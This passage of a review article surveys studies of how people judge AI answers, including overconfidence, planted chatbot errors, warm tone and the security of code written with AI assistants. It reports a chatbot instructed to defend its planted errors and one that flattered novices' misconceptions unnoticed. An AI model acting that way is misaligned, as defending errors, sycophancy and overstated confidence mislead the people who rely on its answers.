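The hedged explanations also differed from the confident ones in content. The prompt asked the model to explain why it was not sure, so it gave reasons for doubt, and one short explanation ended by naming a different answer. In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers addressed this by having the models rewrite their original explanations to sound more or less certain. The results were similar, with an AUC of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2.

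Matched wording improved participants' discrimination, but it did not make their own answers more accurate when they chose them after rating each multiple-choice answer. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to choose a better one. A programmer who is new to security may be in the same position when an assistant hedges about its password code, unless they can look the matter up or ask someone.

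### How a model's answer changes people's own confidence

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) first measured how well people judge their own answers. They generated yes-or-no questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a public database, so that answering usually took some reasoning. Each participant answered ten questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. A bonus scheme paid the most for honest estimates.

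The 545 people in the main analysis got 66% of the questions right and were 70% confident on average. GPT-4o was about as accurate, at 68%, but its stated confidence averaged 94%. People were also better than GPT-4o at recognizing when they didn't know. They gave nearly 35% of their answers a confidence of exactly 50%, and 54% of those answers were right. When they were certain of an answer, they were right only 81% of the time.

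The four-point overconfidence is partly due to the researchers excluding 43 people who had not reported at least 50% confidence on more than half of the questions. Confidence below 50% makes little sense on a yes-or-no question, since the person should switch to the other answer. With everyone included, average confidence was about 67% and accuracy about 65%, so people were close to well calibrated.

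In a second experiment, 1,161 people answered ten questions each and could then revise every answer. One group received no help. Another group saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third group also saw the model's stated confidence.

| Group | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after | Overconfidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 points |
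| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| Answer and stated confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

Using the models made people more accurate, but it raised their confidence by more. The three models averaged about 70% on these questions, so participants were about as accurate as if they had copied every answer. Showing people the model's stated confidence made them considerably more confident but not clearly more accurate.

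Participants saw only a line such as "GPT-4o answered Yes to this question", with no explanation. Fluent prose may make overconfidence worse, but this result shows that overconfidence can occur without it.

The harm came mostly from answers the models were less sure of. When a model's stated confidence was above 90%, seeing its answer raised people's accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points and changed their overconfidence little. When stated confidence was lower, usually between 80% and 90%, accuracy did not improve, but overconfidence rose by 13 points, or 16 if people saw the confidence figure. Participants who saw "85%" had no way to know that it was a sign of a weak answer from these models, and would reasonably have taken it as encouragement.

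Extra confidence matters when people use it to decide how much to stake on an answer or whether to check it, though it doesn't lower their score in a quiz that rewards only right answers. A programmer who feels 85% sure of code that has a 70% chance of being right will probably test it too little.

### What people do with planted errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, researchers planted errors in a GPT-4 chatbot's replies and recorded how 77 people worked with the replies. The participants came from two universities, were 22 years old on average and used their own computers.

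Participants did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. They also summarized a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, misreported 11 details of the article and offered 20 false travel facts, such as incorrect admission prices. It had instructions to defend these errors if questioned.

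For the summary and the trip, overreliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the ranking, it was how much worse a person did with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. The researchers used a clustering program to group similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and looked for groups in which overreliance was unusually high or low. They found five patterns:

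| Task | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copied and pasted 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied and pasted 1 to 3 times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards |
| Summary and trip | No matching pattern | Read the task carefully at the start |
| Ranking | Returned to the chatbot for each item | Read its reply, then ranked the items on their own |
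| Summary | Scrolled quickly and moved long blocks of text | Made small edits at specific places |
| Ranking | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

These are correlations, and some are almost automatic, because anyone who pastes more of a text that contains errors will end up with more errors, whatever they believe about the text. Participants may also have copied heavily to finish on time, since the researchers had told them to use the chatbot and set the time limit so that they would need it. A browser that warned everyone who pastes several paragraphs a minute would therefore warn some people who were only in a hurry.

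The last pattern involved only nine people, but it is the most relevant to someone who distrusts a piece of code, because these people had noticed that something was wrong. One typed "But there is no air on the moon?", a sensible objection in a task where the chatbot recommended taking matches. Another argued with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me".

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes three things that many studies conflate: skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance. The nine participants were skeptical but relied on the answer anyway, because they took their doubts to the model that had made the error. The model had been instructed to defend every error, which made the problem worse than it might be in real use, since models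 can often find flaws in their own work when asked, as the coding agents in the previous section did.

### Who checks, and what a warm tone changes

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made it easy for participants to check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which was right on three questions and wrong on three. A button next to the chatbot opened a Google search, and participants could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy.

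The researchers had planned to use questions that earlier models had got wrong, but newer models could answer most of them, so they wrote most of the questions themselves, on points where online sources conflict. One question was which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognize themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but the wrong version of the chatbot's answer was Asian elephants, whose better-known result came in 2006.

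Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never did. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Visiting more websites did not predict better accuracy, perhaps because many sites repeated the same mistakes. Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who seeks a second opinion.

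People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other websites. They were more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot, much like the nine people in the planted-error study. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude participants brought with them, but they measured it at the end, after participants had seen three wrong answers. That experience could have changed both how much participants trusted chatbots and how they checked the answers.

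The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants saw answers in a neutral tone. The others saw the same content from a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words throughout, and ended with a friendly offer to continue. Tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but those with the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often. In the fitted model, an average participant facing an average question agrees with a wrong answer about 35% of the time when the chatbot is neutral and 53% when it is warm.

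Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but it probably made people more willing to agree with the chatbot in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the chatbot was right, estimated agreement was about 75% for the neutral version and 85% for the warm one. In terms of odds, this effect is nearly as large as the one for wrong answers, and it only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers). Warmth had no clear effect on how often people reached the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong, since someone who rejects one wrong option may choose another. The finding is plausible but needs repeating with more people and more than six questions.

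### Which cues readers use

A cue is any feature of an answer or its setting that makes a reader more or less inclined to believe the answer. The table separates cues that researchers varied from cues that they only observed alongside trust or that participants reported.

| Cue | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | Manipulated | Confidence rose and fell with the wording; seeing a model's percentage added to overconfidence |
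| Length | Manipulated, together with detail | Longer explanations raised confidence but did not improve discrimination |
| Warm tone | Manipulated | More agreement with wrong answers, and probably with right ones |
| Fluency | Not varied in these experiments | People cite it as a reason for trust |
| Agreement with prior belief | Correlated | People tend not to check what confirms their beliefs |
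| Familiarity with the topic | Correlated | More agreement with both right and wrong answers |
| Agreement between sources | Reported by participants | The most common reason for choosing an answer |

Steyvers and colleagues did not separate length from detail, because their longer explanations also contained more reasons. To test each separately, they would have had to pad some short explanations with empty words and add facts to others without changing the word count. It is therefore unclear whether readers respond to the amount of text or to the impression of careful thought.

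People blame fluency for overreliance more often than any other cue, but these experiments tested it least, because every answer in them was fluent. Yazan and colleagues cite two earlier studies that come closer to testing it. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) found that some participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) found that people judged information more credible in a conversation than as static text like a Wikipedia page, though the two formats differ in more than fluency. As Blanchard and colleagues note, right and wrong answers can be equally fluent, so judging by fluency doesn't help readers tell them apart.

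The evidence on tone is mixed. Blanchard and colleagues' review includes a quiz experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025), whose title reports that polite AI "mitigates user susceptibility" to invented answers. Politeness differs from warmth, since a chatbot can be courteous without emojis or praise. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that every friendly style makes people more gullible.

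In the warmth study, participants who felt more familiar with a topic agreed more with the chatbot and were less accurate when it was wrong. By contrast, participants who knew more about how chatbots work, including terms such as "hallucination" and "token", were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although they did not check its answers more often. They may have been better at judging what they found, but the researchers didn't test this.

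Agreement between sources is a reasonable sign that an answer is correct if the sources are independent. In the warmth study, though, all participants saw the chatbot's answer first, and a single website that supported it may have been enough to convince them. A programmer might find the same MD5 code in an assistant's reply and an old tutorial, but the model may well have learned the code from tutorials like that one.

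### When readers reject right answers

People also reject answers they should accept. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants overrode the model in 18% of responses. Of these overrides, 39% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 33% did the opposite. Participants did have some sense of where the model was weak, since it was right less often in the cases they overrode than overall, where its accuracy was about 50%. But they would have done slightly better by never overriding it.

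In the study by Sun, Li and colleagues, seeing the model's answer barely changed the accuracy or overconfidence of participants who were already confident in their own. Some probably ignored good advice, but others were already right or got the same answer from the model. The published averages don't separate these cases.

In the warmth study, people who thought a question was difficult for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with its answer. A rise of one standard deviation in this rating, about two points on a seven-point scale, was associated with roughly 85% lower odds of accepting a wrong answer and 79% lower odds of accepting a right one, so this doubt did little to separate wrong answers from right ones. However, participants rated difficulty after choosing their answer, so some could have called a question hard because they had already decided that the chatbot was wrong.

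Some people rejected chatbots on principle. One participant wrote, "I don't think AI or chatbots are trustworthy". That attitude was fairly reasonable in an experiment where the chatbot was wrong half the time, but it would lead people to reject many correct answers from an assistant that was usually right. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2024), in which some people hesitated to accept a model's predictions even when it was substantially more accurate than humans.

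### Why quiz results may not carry over to work

The stakes in these experiments were low. Participants in the warmth study earned an accuracy reward of 10 pence per question, and wrong answers had no lasting consequences for them. Programmers who must maintain their code, or whose employer would suffer from a breach, have more reason to check. But they may also face tighter deadlines and be able to blame the tool if something goes wrong, so overreliance could be higher or lower among them than in the experiments.

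Errors were also unusually common in the warmth study and the multiple-choice experiments, where the chatbots were wrong about half the time. This gave participants many chances to become suspicious. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions of this kind. Readers who rarely see errors may become less watchful, so the experiments could understate how likely they are to accept an error when one appears. The experiments could also overstate the total harm, because current models give readers fewer errors to accept.

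Participants in the quiz experiments also received a ready-made question, usually with a short list of answers. At work, people have to decide what to ask and which facts to include. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) that shows how much this can matter. In it, 1,298 members of the public read descriptions of a patient's situation, then tried to identify relevant conditions and decide what care to seek. On their own, the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using their usual resources.

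## Programming experiments with and without an AI assistant

Six experiments published between 2022 and 2026 compared the security of code that people wrote with and without an AI assistant. In one, people with an assistant wrote less secure code. In the others, the assistant made little difference or seemed to help slightly.

### Less secure code with an early assistant

The evidence of harm comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed the work of 47 people from two large American universities and four companies. Two-thirds were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professional programmers. Participants had to show that they could read a simple loop but didn't need to know anything about security.

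The researchers randomly gave 33 participants an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The other 14 worked without one. Both groups could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew the problems were related to security. People with the assistant typed requests into a separate panel and copied over any output they wanted to use.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
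|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files, but only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The clearest single flaw was in the database task, where 36% of the assisted participants wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. The assistant often wrote queries that worked but inserted the student's name directly into the SQL text.

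In the file task, the program had to refuse any file outside a folder called `/safedir`. The assistant typically wrote code that checked whether the path started with `/safedir`. A path such as `/safedir/../secrets` passes that check, even though `..` leads back out of the folder. A link inside the folder that points to a file elsewhere also passes. One participant asked the assistant for this restriction, received the simple check and submitted it.

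The signing task shows how using an assistant can lead people to miss a security warning. The task involved digital signatures, which let a recipient check who wrote a message. The assistant often chose libraries whose own documentation says they are insecure, and people who paste in the code may never read that documentation. One participant received insecure code that failed because a line was missing. They used the error message to work out which library to load, wrote tests that checked only whether the code worked, and submitted the answer when it passed.

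In the C task, however, the assistant kept answering in JavaScript or other languages, and no participant copied its output directly. The task therefore shows little about what happens when people accept generated code.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the phrase "significantly less secure code" in the paper's abstract suggests. Perry and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for student status, years of programming and whether participants had taken a security class. Across all five tasks, the odds of a secure answer were about 47% lower with the assistant, but p was 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from a 72% reduction to a 2% increase.

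In the regression, only the encryption task had a group effect with a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.018). Running several tests makes it more likely that one gives a low p-value by chance, so the paper also gives stricter thresholds that correct for this. The p-value for encryption is above its corrected threshold of 0.01, so none of the five group effects is significant after the correction. The simple comparisons for signing (p = 0.039) and SQL injection (p = 0.041) did not include such a correction.

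Results on four of the five tasks suggest harm, so it is plausible that this assistant made code less secure, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, largely because the control group was small. Each person in that group accounts for seven percentage points, and the 3% and 21% for signing are one person out of 33 and three out of 14.

### Trust within the assisted group

Participants also rated how much they trusted the assistant to write secure code. On every task, participants who gave insecure answers trusted it more than those who gave secure ones. On the file task, the average rating was 4.0 for the insecure group and 1.5 for the secure group. On the signing task, the averages were 3.53 and 1.0.

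The ratings are not enough to conclude that trust led people to accept bad code. Only about four assisted participants had a secure answer to the file task, and only one did for the signing task, so the low average trust ratings come from very few people. Participants also gave the ratings after they had finished, so some may have trusted the assistant less because they had caught it making a mistake, which would also have improved their answers.

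How often people copied the assistant's code is better evidence of reliance. In the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their editor, while those with security experience copied 7%. The gap was similar for encryption (22% and 9%) but absent for signing (15% and 17%). In 87% of the secure answers, participants had substantially changed the assistant's code. Some participants said they relied on the assistant because they lacked knowledge themselves. One, who was weak at JavaScript, wrote, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did".

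Only about 1% of the prompts to the assistant contained words about security or safety, even though the participants knew what the problems were about.

### Small or no differences in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found no such harm. They had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, where programmers manage memory by hand and small mistakes can create serious vulnerabilities. The students had two weeks to complete 11 functions, such as adding an item or saving the list to a file. Half had an assistant that suggested the next lines as they typed. It was based on a weaker Codex model than the one in the previous experiment. The researchers asked the students to get as much of the program working as possible.

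Three of the researchers then spent 22 hours together reading all the submissions and marking the security bugs, without knowing which group each submission came from. They counted a bug as severe if its type was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses.

The 10% in the result's frequent summary, "at most 10% more severe bugs", is a limit the researchers chose, not an increase they observed. They tested whether they could rule out the assisted group having over 10% more severe bugs per line of code. The method comes from medicine, where a trial may need to show that a new treatment's side effects are not much worse than those of the old one. The researchers could rule out such an increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result narrowly missed significance for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The observed rates were lower in the assisted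 group, by up to 22%.

Counting bugs per line probably favors the assistant, though. In functions that compiled, the assisted group averaged 2.21 severe bugs per function and the unassisted group averaged 2.09. The number of bugs in a program matters more to an attacker than the number per line. The difference is small by either measure, and students wrote about two severe bugs per function even without the assistant.

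Sandoval and colleagues also traced the sources of the assisted group's 564 bugs. Students had typed 63% of them, and 36% came from suggestions, sometimes with edits. Because students had also typed 60% of the code, they and the assistant introduced bugs at about the same rate. The assistant still spread some errors, such as the common mistake of storing the address of an item's name instead of copying the name, which meant the program could later read memory it had already released. This mistake usually first appeared in a suggestion, but in other cases the student made it first and the assistant then repeated it elsewhere. Current coding agents similarly copy vulnerabilities from the code around them.

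Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) also used C in a smaller experiment, reported in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*. They recruited 25 people, mostly graduate students and nearly all new to GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant that then ran on Codex. They told everyone to write secure code, and each participant solved one problem with Copilot and one without. Each solution received a score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant it contained none of the vulnerabilities on a checklist.

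Seventeen people submitted valid solutions to both problems. Their scores averaged 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without it. Scores on the harder problem, which involved carrying out transactions from a file, were higher with Copilot, while the sign-in problem showed no effect. Only 18 people, split between the two conditions, had a valid solution to the harder problem, so the higher scores are weak evidence of a benefit.

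### Professional developers with newer assistants

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the six experiments. The researchers analyzed the work of 159 developers hired through Upwork, a freelancing website. Of these, 53 used no AI, 53 used the free version of Google's Gemini, and 53 used the paid version. The developers built part of a Python web application where users could register, log in, and add or delete links. The researchers told all of them to pay attention to security.

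A solution earned one point for each of five vulnerabilities it avoided. Among the 138 people whose programs worked, the average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077 for the three groups together). A modest benefit is still quite possible, because the comparison between paid Gemini and no AI came close to significance even after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065).

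The totals also hide large differences between the vulnerabilities:

| Share of working solutions with the vulnerability | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site where the visitor is logged in. Nearly every solution was vulnerable to this attack, with or without AI. Only four participants reported doing anything to prevent it, while 19 reported guarding against SQL injection. Jost and colleagues suggest that developers were less aware of forged requests. If so, Gemini may have helped mainly with the dangers that people already thought to ask about. Even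 for those, its first answers were not always safe, and one participant reported that it initially stored passwords as plain text.

The comparison has some problems. The researchers excluded another 30 people for breaking the rules on AI use, 14 of them from the free Gemini group. They then left out programs that didn't work, which removed 12 of the 53 people in that group but only three in the paid group. The people who remained may therefore differ in more than the tool they used. Another problem is that most people in the control group normally programmed with AI, and 34 of the 47 with working programs would have liked to have it.

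In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 freelance developers do two Java tasks, one with a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-4o and one without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. Participants knew that the researchers would grade both tasks for correctness and security.

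Copilot helped participants write working code but did not significantly improve its security, and nobody produced a fully secure solution. Only two participants explicitly considered security in their prompts. Helping people write working code without making it more secure is worrying, because a program that runs is more likely to reach users than one that fails.

### Password storage before and after AI assistants

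Studies of password storage, which began before AI assistants were common, show what developers do when nobody mentions security. The experiments above don't, except perhaps the one with the shopping list. In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) had 40 computer science students build the registration page of a social network. They told half of the students to store passwords securely. The other half believed the study was about the usability of programming tools.

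Of the 20 students who received no security instruction, none stored the passwords securely and only two tried. Of the 20 who received it, 12 achieved some level of security. Eight of the uninstructed students did not know that hashing and salting mattered for this task, while others put function first or thought security was not part of the job. Some students in such studies also said they would have done better for a real company. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019) followed up on that claim with freelance developers hired for a similar task, who also seldom stored passwords securely unless asked.

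In *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (2026), Yardim, Serafini and colleagues repeated both studies after ChatGPT had become popular. They tested 21 computer science students in a laboratory in 2023 and 80 freelancers online in 2024. Some participants were told to use an AI tool of their choice, some to store the passwords securely, some to do both, and the rest received no extra instructions. The researchers scored password storage from 0 to 7, where 6 meant that it met the industry standard.

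The freelancers, 20 in each condition, had these average scores on their first submission:

| | No security instruction | Told to store passwords securely |
|---|---|---|
| No AI instruction | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Told to use AI | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The security instruction made a large difference, whether or not freelancers were also told to use AI. Telling them to use AI did not raise the average score, with or without the security instruction. Without the security instruction, 17 of the 20 freelancers told to use AI submitted code that stored passwords in a form anyone with access to the database could read, as did 15 of the 20 who were not told to use it. Many of the assistants could have provided a safe method, but most people evidently did not ask for one.

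Of the 40 freelancers told to use AI, 28 reported using an assistant, as did 18 of the 40 who were not told to. Because people chose whether to use AI, users and non-users may have differed from the start. This matters for one of the paper's main conclusions, that AI use improved security among people given both the AI instruction and the security instruction. In that group, the 13 who used AI averaged 4.6 points and the seven who did not averaged 0.9. But those seven had ignored the AI instruction, and six of them also submitted readable passwords despite the security instruction. They may have been careless or misunderstood the task. Among people given only the security instruction, who could follow it without using AI, AI users averaged 4.2 and non-users 3.7.

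Yardim and colleagues also credit AI with raising scores above those of freelancers in an older study, whose first submissions averaged 0.4 without a security instruction and 1.8 with one. But they recruited from a different website several years later. Only four people in the new group without any instruction stored passwords securely at first, and three of them had not used AI, so that part of the improvement must have another cause.

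In the laboratory sessions, one student got good advice from ChatGPT but still ended up with insecure code. The student asked about password hashing, and ChatGPT recommended bcrypt with a salt and gave sample code. After having trouble importing the library that bcrypt needed, the student wrote, "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password", although the rules did not forbid adding one. ChatGPT then gave an example that used SHA-256 without a salt, which the student accepted. SHA-256 is sound for many purposes, but it is fast, and using it without a salt to store passwords has the same weaknesses as the MD5 code described at the beginning. The solution scored 2 out of 7. The student also said that they trusted AI on security because they lacked experience in the subject.

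Another student did the reverse. When the student asked about checking passwords, ChatGPT mentioned bcrypt, and the student adopted every suggestion except that one. The student accepted the parts needed to make the page work but ignored correct security advice, which is underreliance within otherwise heavy reliance. The highest-scoring student read an independent security guide and chose the method it recommended before asking an assistant for the code.

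### Programming experience and security experience

All of these experiments required some ability to program, so they are mostly about security novices and provide little evidence about people writing their first programs.

Jost and colleagues found that more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. For an increase of one standard deviation in experience, about five years, the paper's text gives an odds ratio of 1.43, meaning 43% higher odds of avoiding a given vulnerability, but its results table gives 1.23. The two figures probably come from different versions of the analysis. Both are statistically significant, but neither is large. If a programmer had a 30% chance of avoiding a vulnerability, five more years of experience would raise it to 38% by the first figure and to about 35% by the second.

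In the same study, people who reported security experience did not score higher than people who reported none, averaging 1.95 points against 2.20. Without AI, the two groups scored about the same (1.81 and 1.80). With paid Gemini, people without security experience averaged 2.68, and people with it averaged 2.00. Jost and colleagues suggest that experienced people may have been overconfident and less attentive. The measure of experience is also crude, since a single course counted as much as a degree or years in a security company. And they did not test whether the effect of Gemini depended on experience, so the high score of the 19 inexperienced people with paid Gemini could be due to chance.

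Other results on experience and training are mixed. In the regression by Perry and colleagues, people who had never taken a security class had about half the odds of a secure answer over the five tasks (p = 0.049), while the benefit of programming experience just missed significance (p = 0.059). Naiakshina and colleagues found no significant effect of Java experience, security classes or having stored passwords before. But 70% of their students had at most two years of Java experience, and none of the half who weren't told to store passwords securely did so, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of experience. An earlier experiment by Acar and colleagues with 307 GitHub users, whose experience varied much more, found that experience helped.

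Programming experience seems to help a little, but the studies only observed it, and experienced developers differ from beginners in other ways that may explain the difference. People who have learned about security don't reliably apply it. In the later password study, the freelancers rated their understanding of security concepts at 5.7 out of 7 on average, yet about half showed misconceptions. Some thought Base64 protected data, but it only rewrites the data in ordinary characters, and anyone can reverse it.

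### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Participants | Assistant | Instruction about security | Security of code with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex | Described problems as security-related | Lower on four of five tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Weaker Codex model | Asked for functionality | About the same |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly graduate students | Copilot, based on Codex | Asked for secure code | About the same overall |
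| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 freelancers | Copilot, based on GPT-4o | Announced a security grade | No significant difference |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 freelancers | Gemini | Asked for attention to security | Slightly higher, not significant |
| Yardim and colleagues | 80 freelancers | Participants' choice | Asked half for secure storage | Depended mostly on the security instruction |

Better models probably explain part of the disagreement. Codex mainly continued whatever code it was given, and its users sometimes struggled even to get code in the right programming language. Later assistants follow instructions and can explain their choices. The drop in insecure password storage with Gemini fits this explanation, as do tests showing that current models can often write secure code on request. But better models can't explain all of the disagreement, because the shopping list experiment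 used a weaker model than the experiment that found harm, and its assisted students still did no worse than those without an assistant.

Signing a message safely depends on choosing a suitable library, and a person without an assistant may come across a warning or a safe example while searching the web. An assistant that supplies the wrong library ends that search early. In the shopping list program, safety depends instead on checking every memory address, which a programmer can't do by looking something up. People do this badly on their own, so an assistant that is equally bad at it doesn't make the code less safe. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in their C task, although participants barely used what the assistant wrote.

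What an experiment can detect also depends on whether participants are asked for security. Without that request, most developers store passwords insecurely with or without help, so an assistant can hardly make the result worse. When participants are asked, the assistant can help those who pass the request on to it. This would explain why an instruction to use AI had no effect by itself in the password study. Asking for security doesn't guarantee a benefit, since Copilot's users knew about the security grade and most still didn't mention security in their prompts.

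Most of the experiments were also too small to detect a moderate effect in either direction, so "no significant difference" among 25 or 44 people is compatible with real harm or real benefit. Chance alone is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the study that found harm and the largest study. Taken at face value, the pooled odds ratio with Codex lies between 0.28 and 1.02, where values below 1 mean less secure code. For paid Gemini, it lies between 1.06 and 2.25 before correction for multiple comparisons. The two studies scored different things, so these ranges are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the assistants had different effects on the tasks given.

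In these experiments, participants chose which pieces of code to use and put them together. None of the assistants was a current coding agent. The results may not apply to people who hand over an entire task, because they make fewer of those choices.

### Insecure code and false confidence

An AI assistant can do harm by making code less secure or by making people more confident in code that is no better than before. The added confidence matters even when the code is no less secure, because a developer who feels sure is less likely to ask for a review.

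Perry and colleagues found that on all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. That comparison is weak evidence because, by the researchers' counts, only about two people without the assistant had insecure encryption. The higher ratings across all the tasks are better evidence.

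Jost and colleagues also asked developers to rate how secure their solutions were. The average ratings were 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, and the researchers report no significance test for these differences. All three groups rated their solutions as fairly secure but avoided only about two of the five vulnerabilities, so most of the false confidence in this study was present without AI.

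People also misjudged the security of their own code before AI assistants existed. Two of the uninstructed students in the 2018 password study believed they had stored passwords securely when they had done nothing to protect them. Many developers in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues also did not recognize that their final code was insecure. To attribute such beliefs to an assistant, researchers need the same ratings from people who worked without one.

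The other experiments seldom made this comparison the main question. Sandoval and colleagues used their final questionnaire to collect background information, and Yardim and colleagues tested their main hypotheses on the code alone. Average ratings of a whole solution also can't show whether a person knows which part is weak. A better experiment would ask people with and without an assistant to estimate the chance that each part of their code contains a vulnerability, then compare those estimates with the flaws reviewers find. This would measure programmers' calibration and discrimination in judging their own work, as the quiz experiments did for readers judging a model's answers.

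## Tests of whether programmers notice wrong answers

Comparing groups with and without an assistant shows which group wrote less secure code, but usually not how many participants received bad advice or how many of those failed to notice it. Other studies give every participant a wrong answer and count how many accept it. In one, programmers missed about 40% of wrong answers even though their task was to judge the answers. In another, where nobody mentioned security, over 95% of students submitted code with a planted security flaw.

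### Judging ChatGPT's answers in 2023

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 Stack Overflow questions. They labelled the answers by hand and found errors in 52% of them. The code usually looked valid because only 2% of its errors were in syntax; most were faulty logic or misuse of a library. Answers to rarely viewed questions contained errors more often (58%) than answers to popular ones (45%).

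The 52% error rate is now out of date. GPT-4 correctly answered 6 of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and later models have improved further. On *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), a test of short factual questions about programming, GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 46.7. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier error rate because the questions are different, but they show that models still made factual errors about code in 2025.

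The part of the study that involved readers depends less on the particular model. Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, compared ChatGPT's answer with the accepted human answer to the same question, without being told which was which. They could run the code and search the web, except for Stack Overflow. Each programmer got through about five of the eight questions in 20 minutes.

The participants failed to identify wrong answers 39.34% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 34.82% of comparisons, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so about 63% of the preferred answers would have been wrong even if preference had nothing to do with correctness. Twelve people judging five questions each make about 60 comparisons and 21 preferences for ChatGPT, so the gap between 63% and 77% is about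 three choices. Participants' preference for ChatGPT's answers evidently did not depend on correctness, but the sample is too small to show that they favored wrong answers.

When asked why they had missed an error, seven of the 12 cited ChatGPT's logical, thorough and easy-to-read explanations. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it. Four said they liked the polite, well-structured language, and one remarked, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Participants gave these reasons after the fact, and the researchers did not test them by varying politeness or completeness. Participants also correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so some may have been judging the source as well as the text.

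A chatbot can also make an error harder to notice by agreeing with it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025), novices worked on a complex problem with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. They did better with the second but rated both as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% did not notice the flattery. Because the misconceptions were their own, they had little reason to question replies that confirmed them.

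### Beginners and errors that a test exposes

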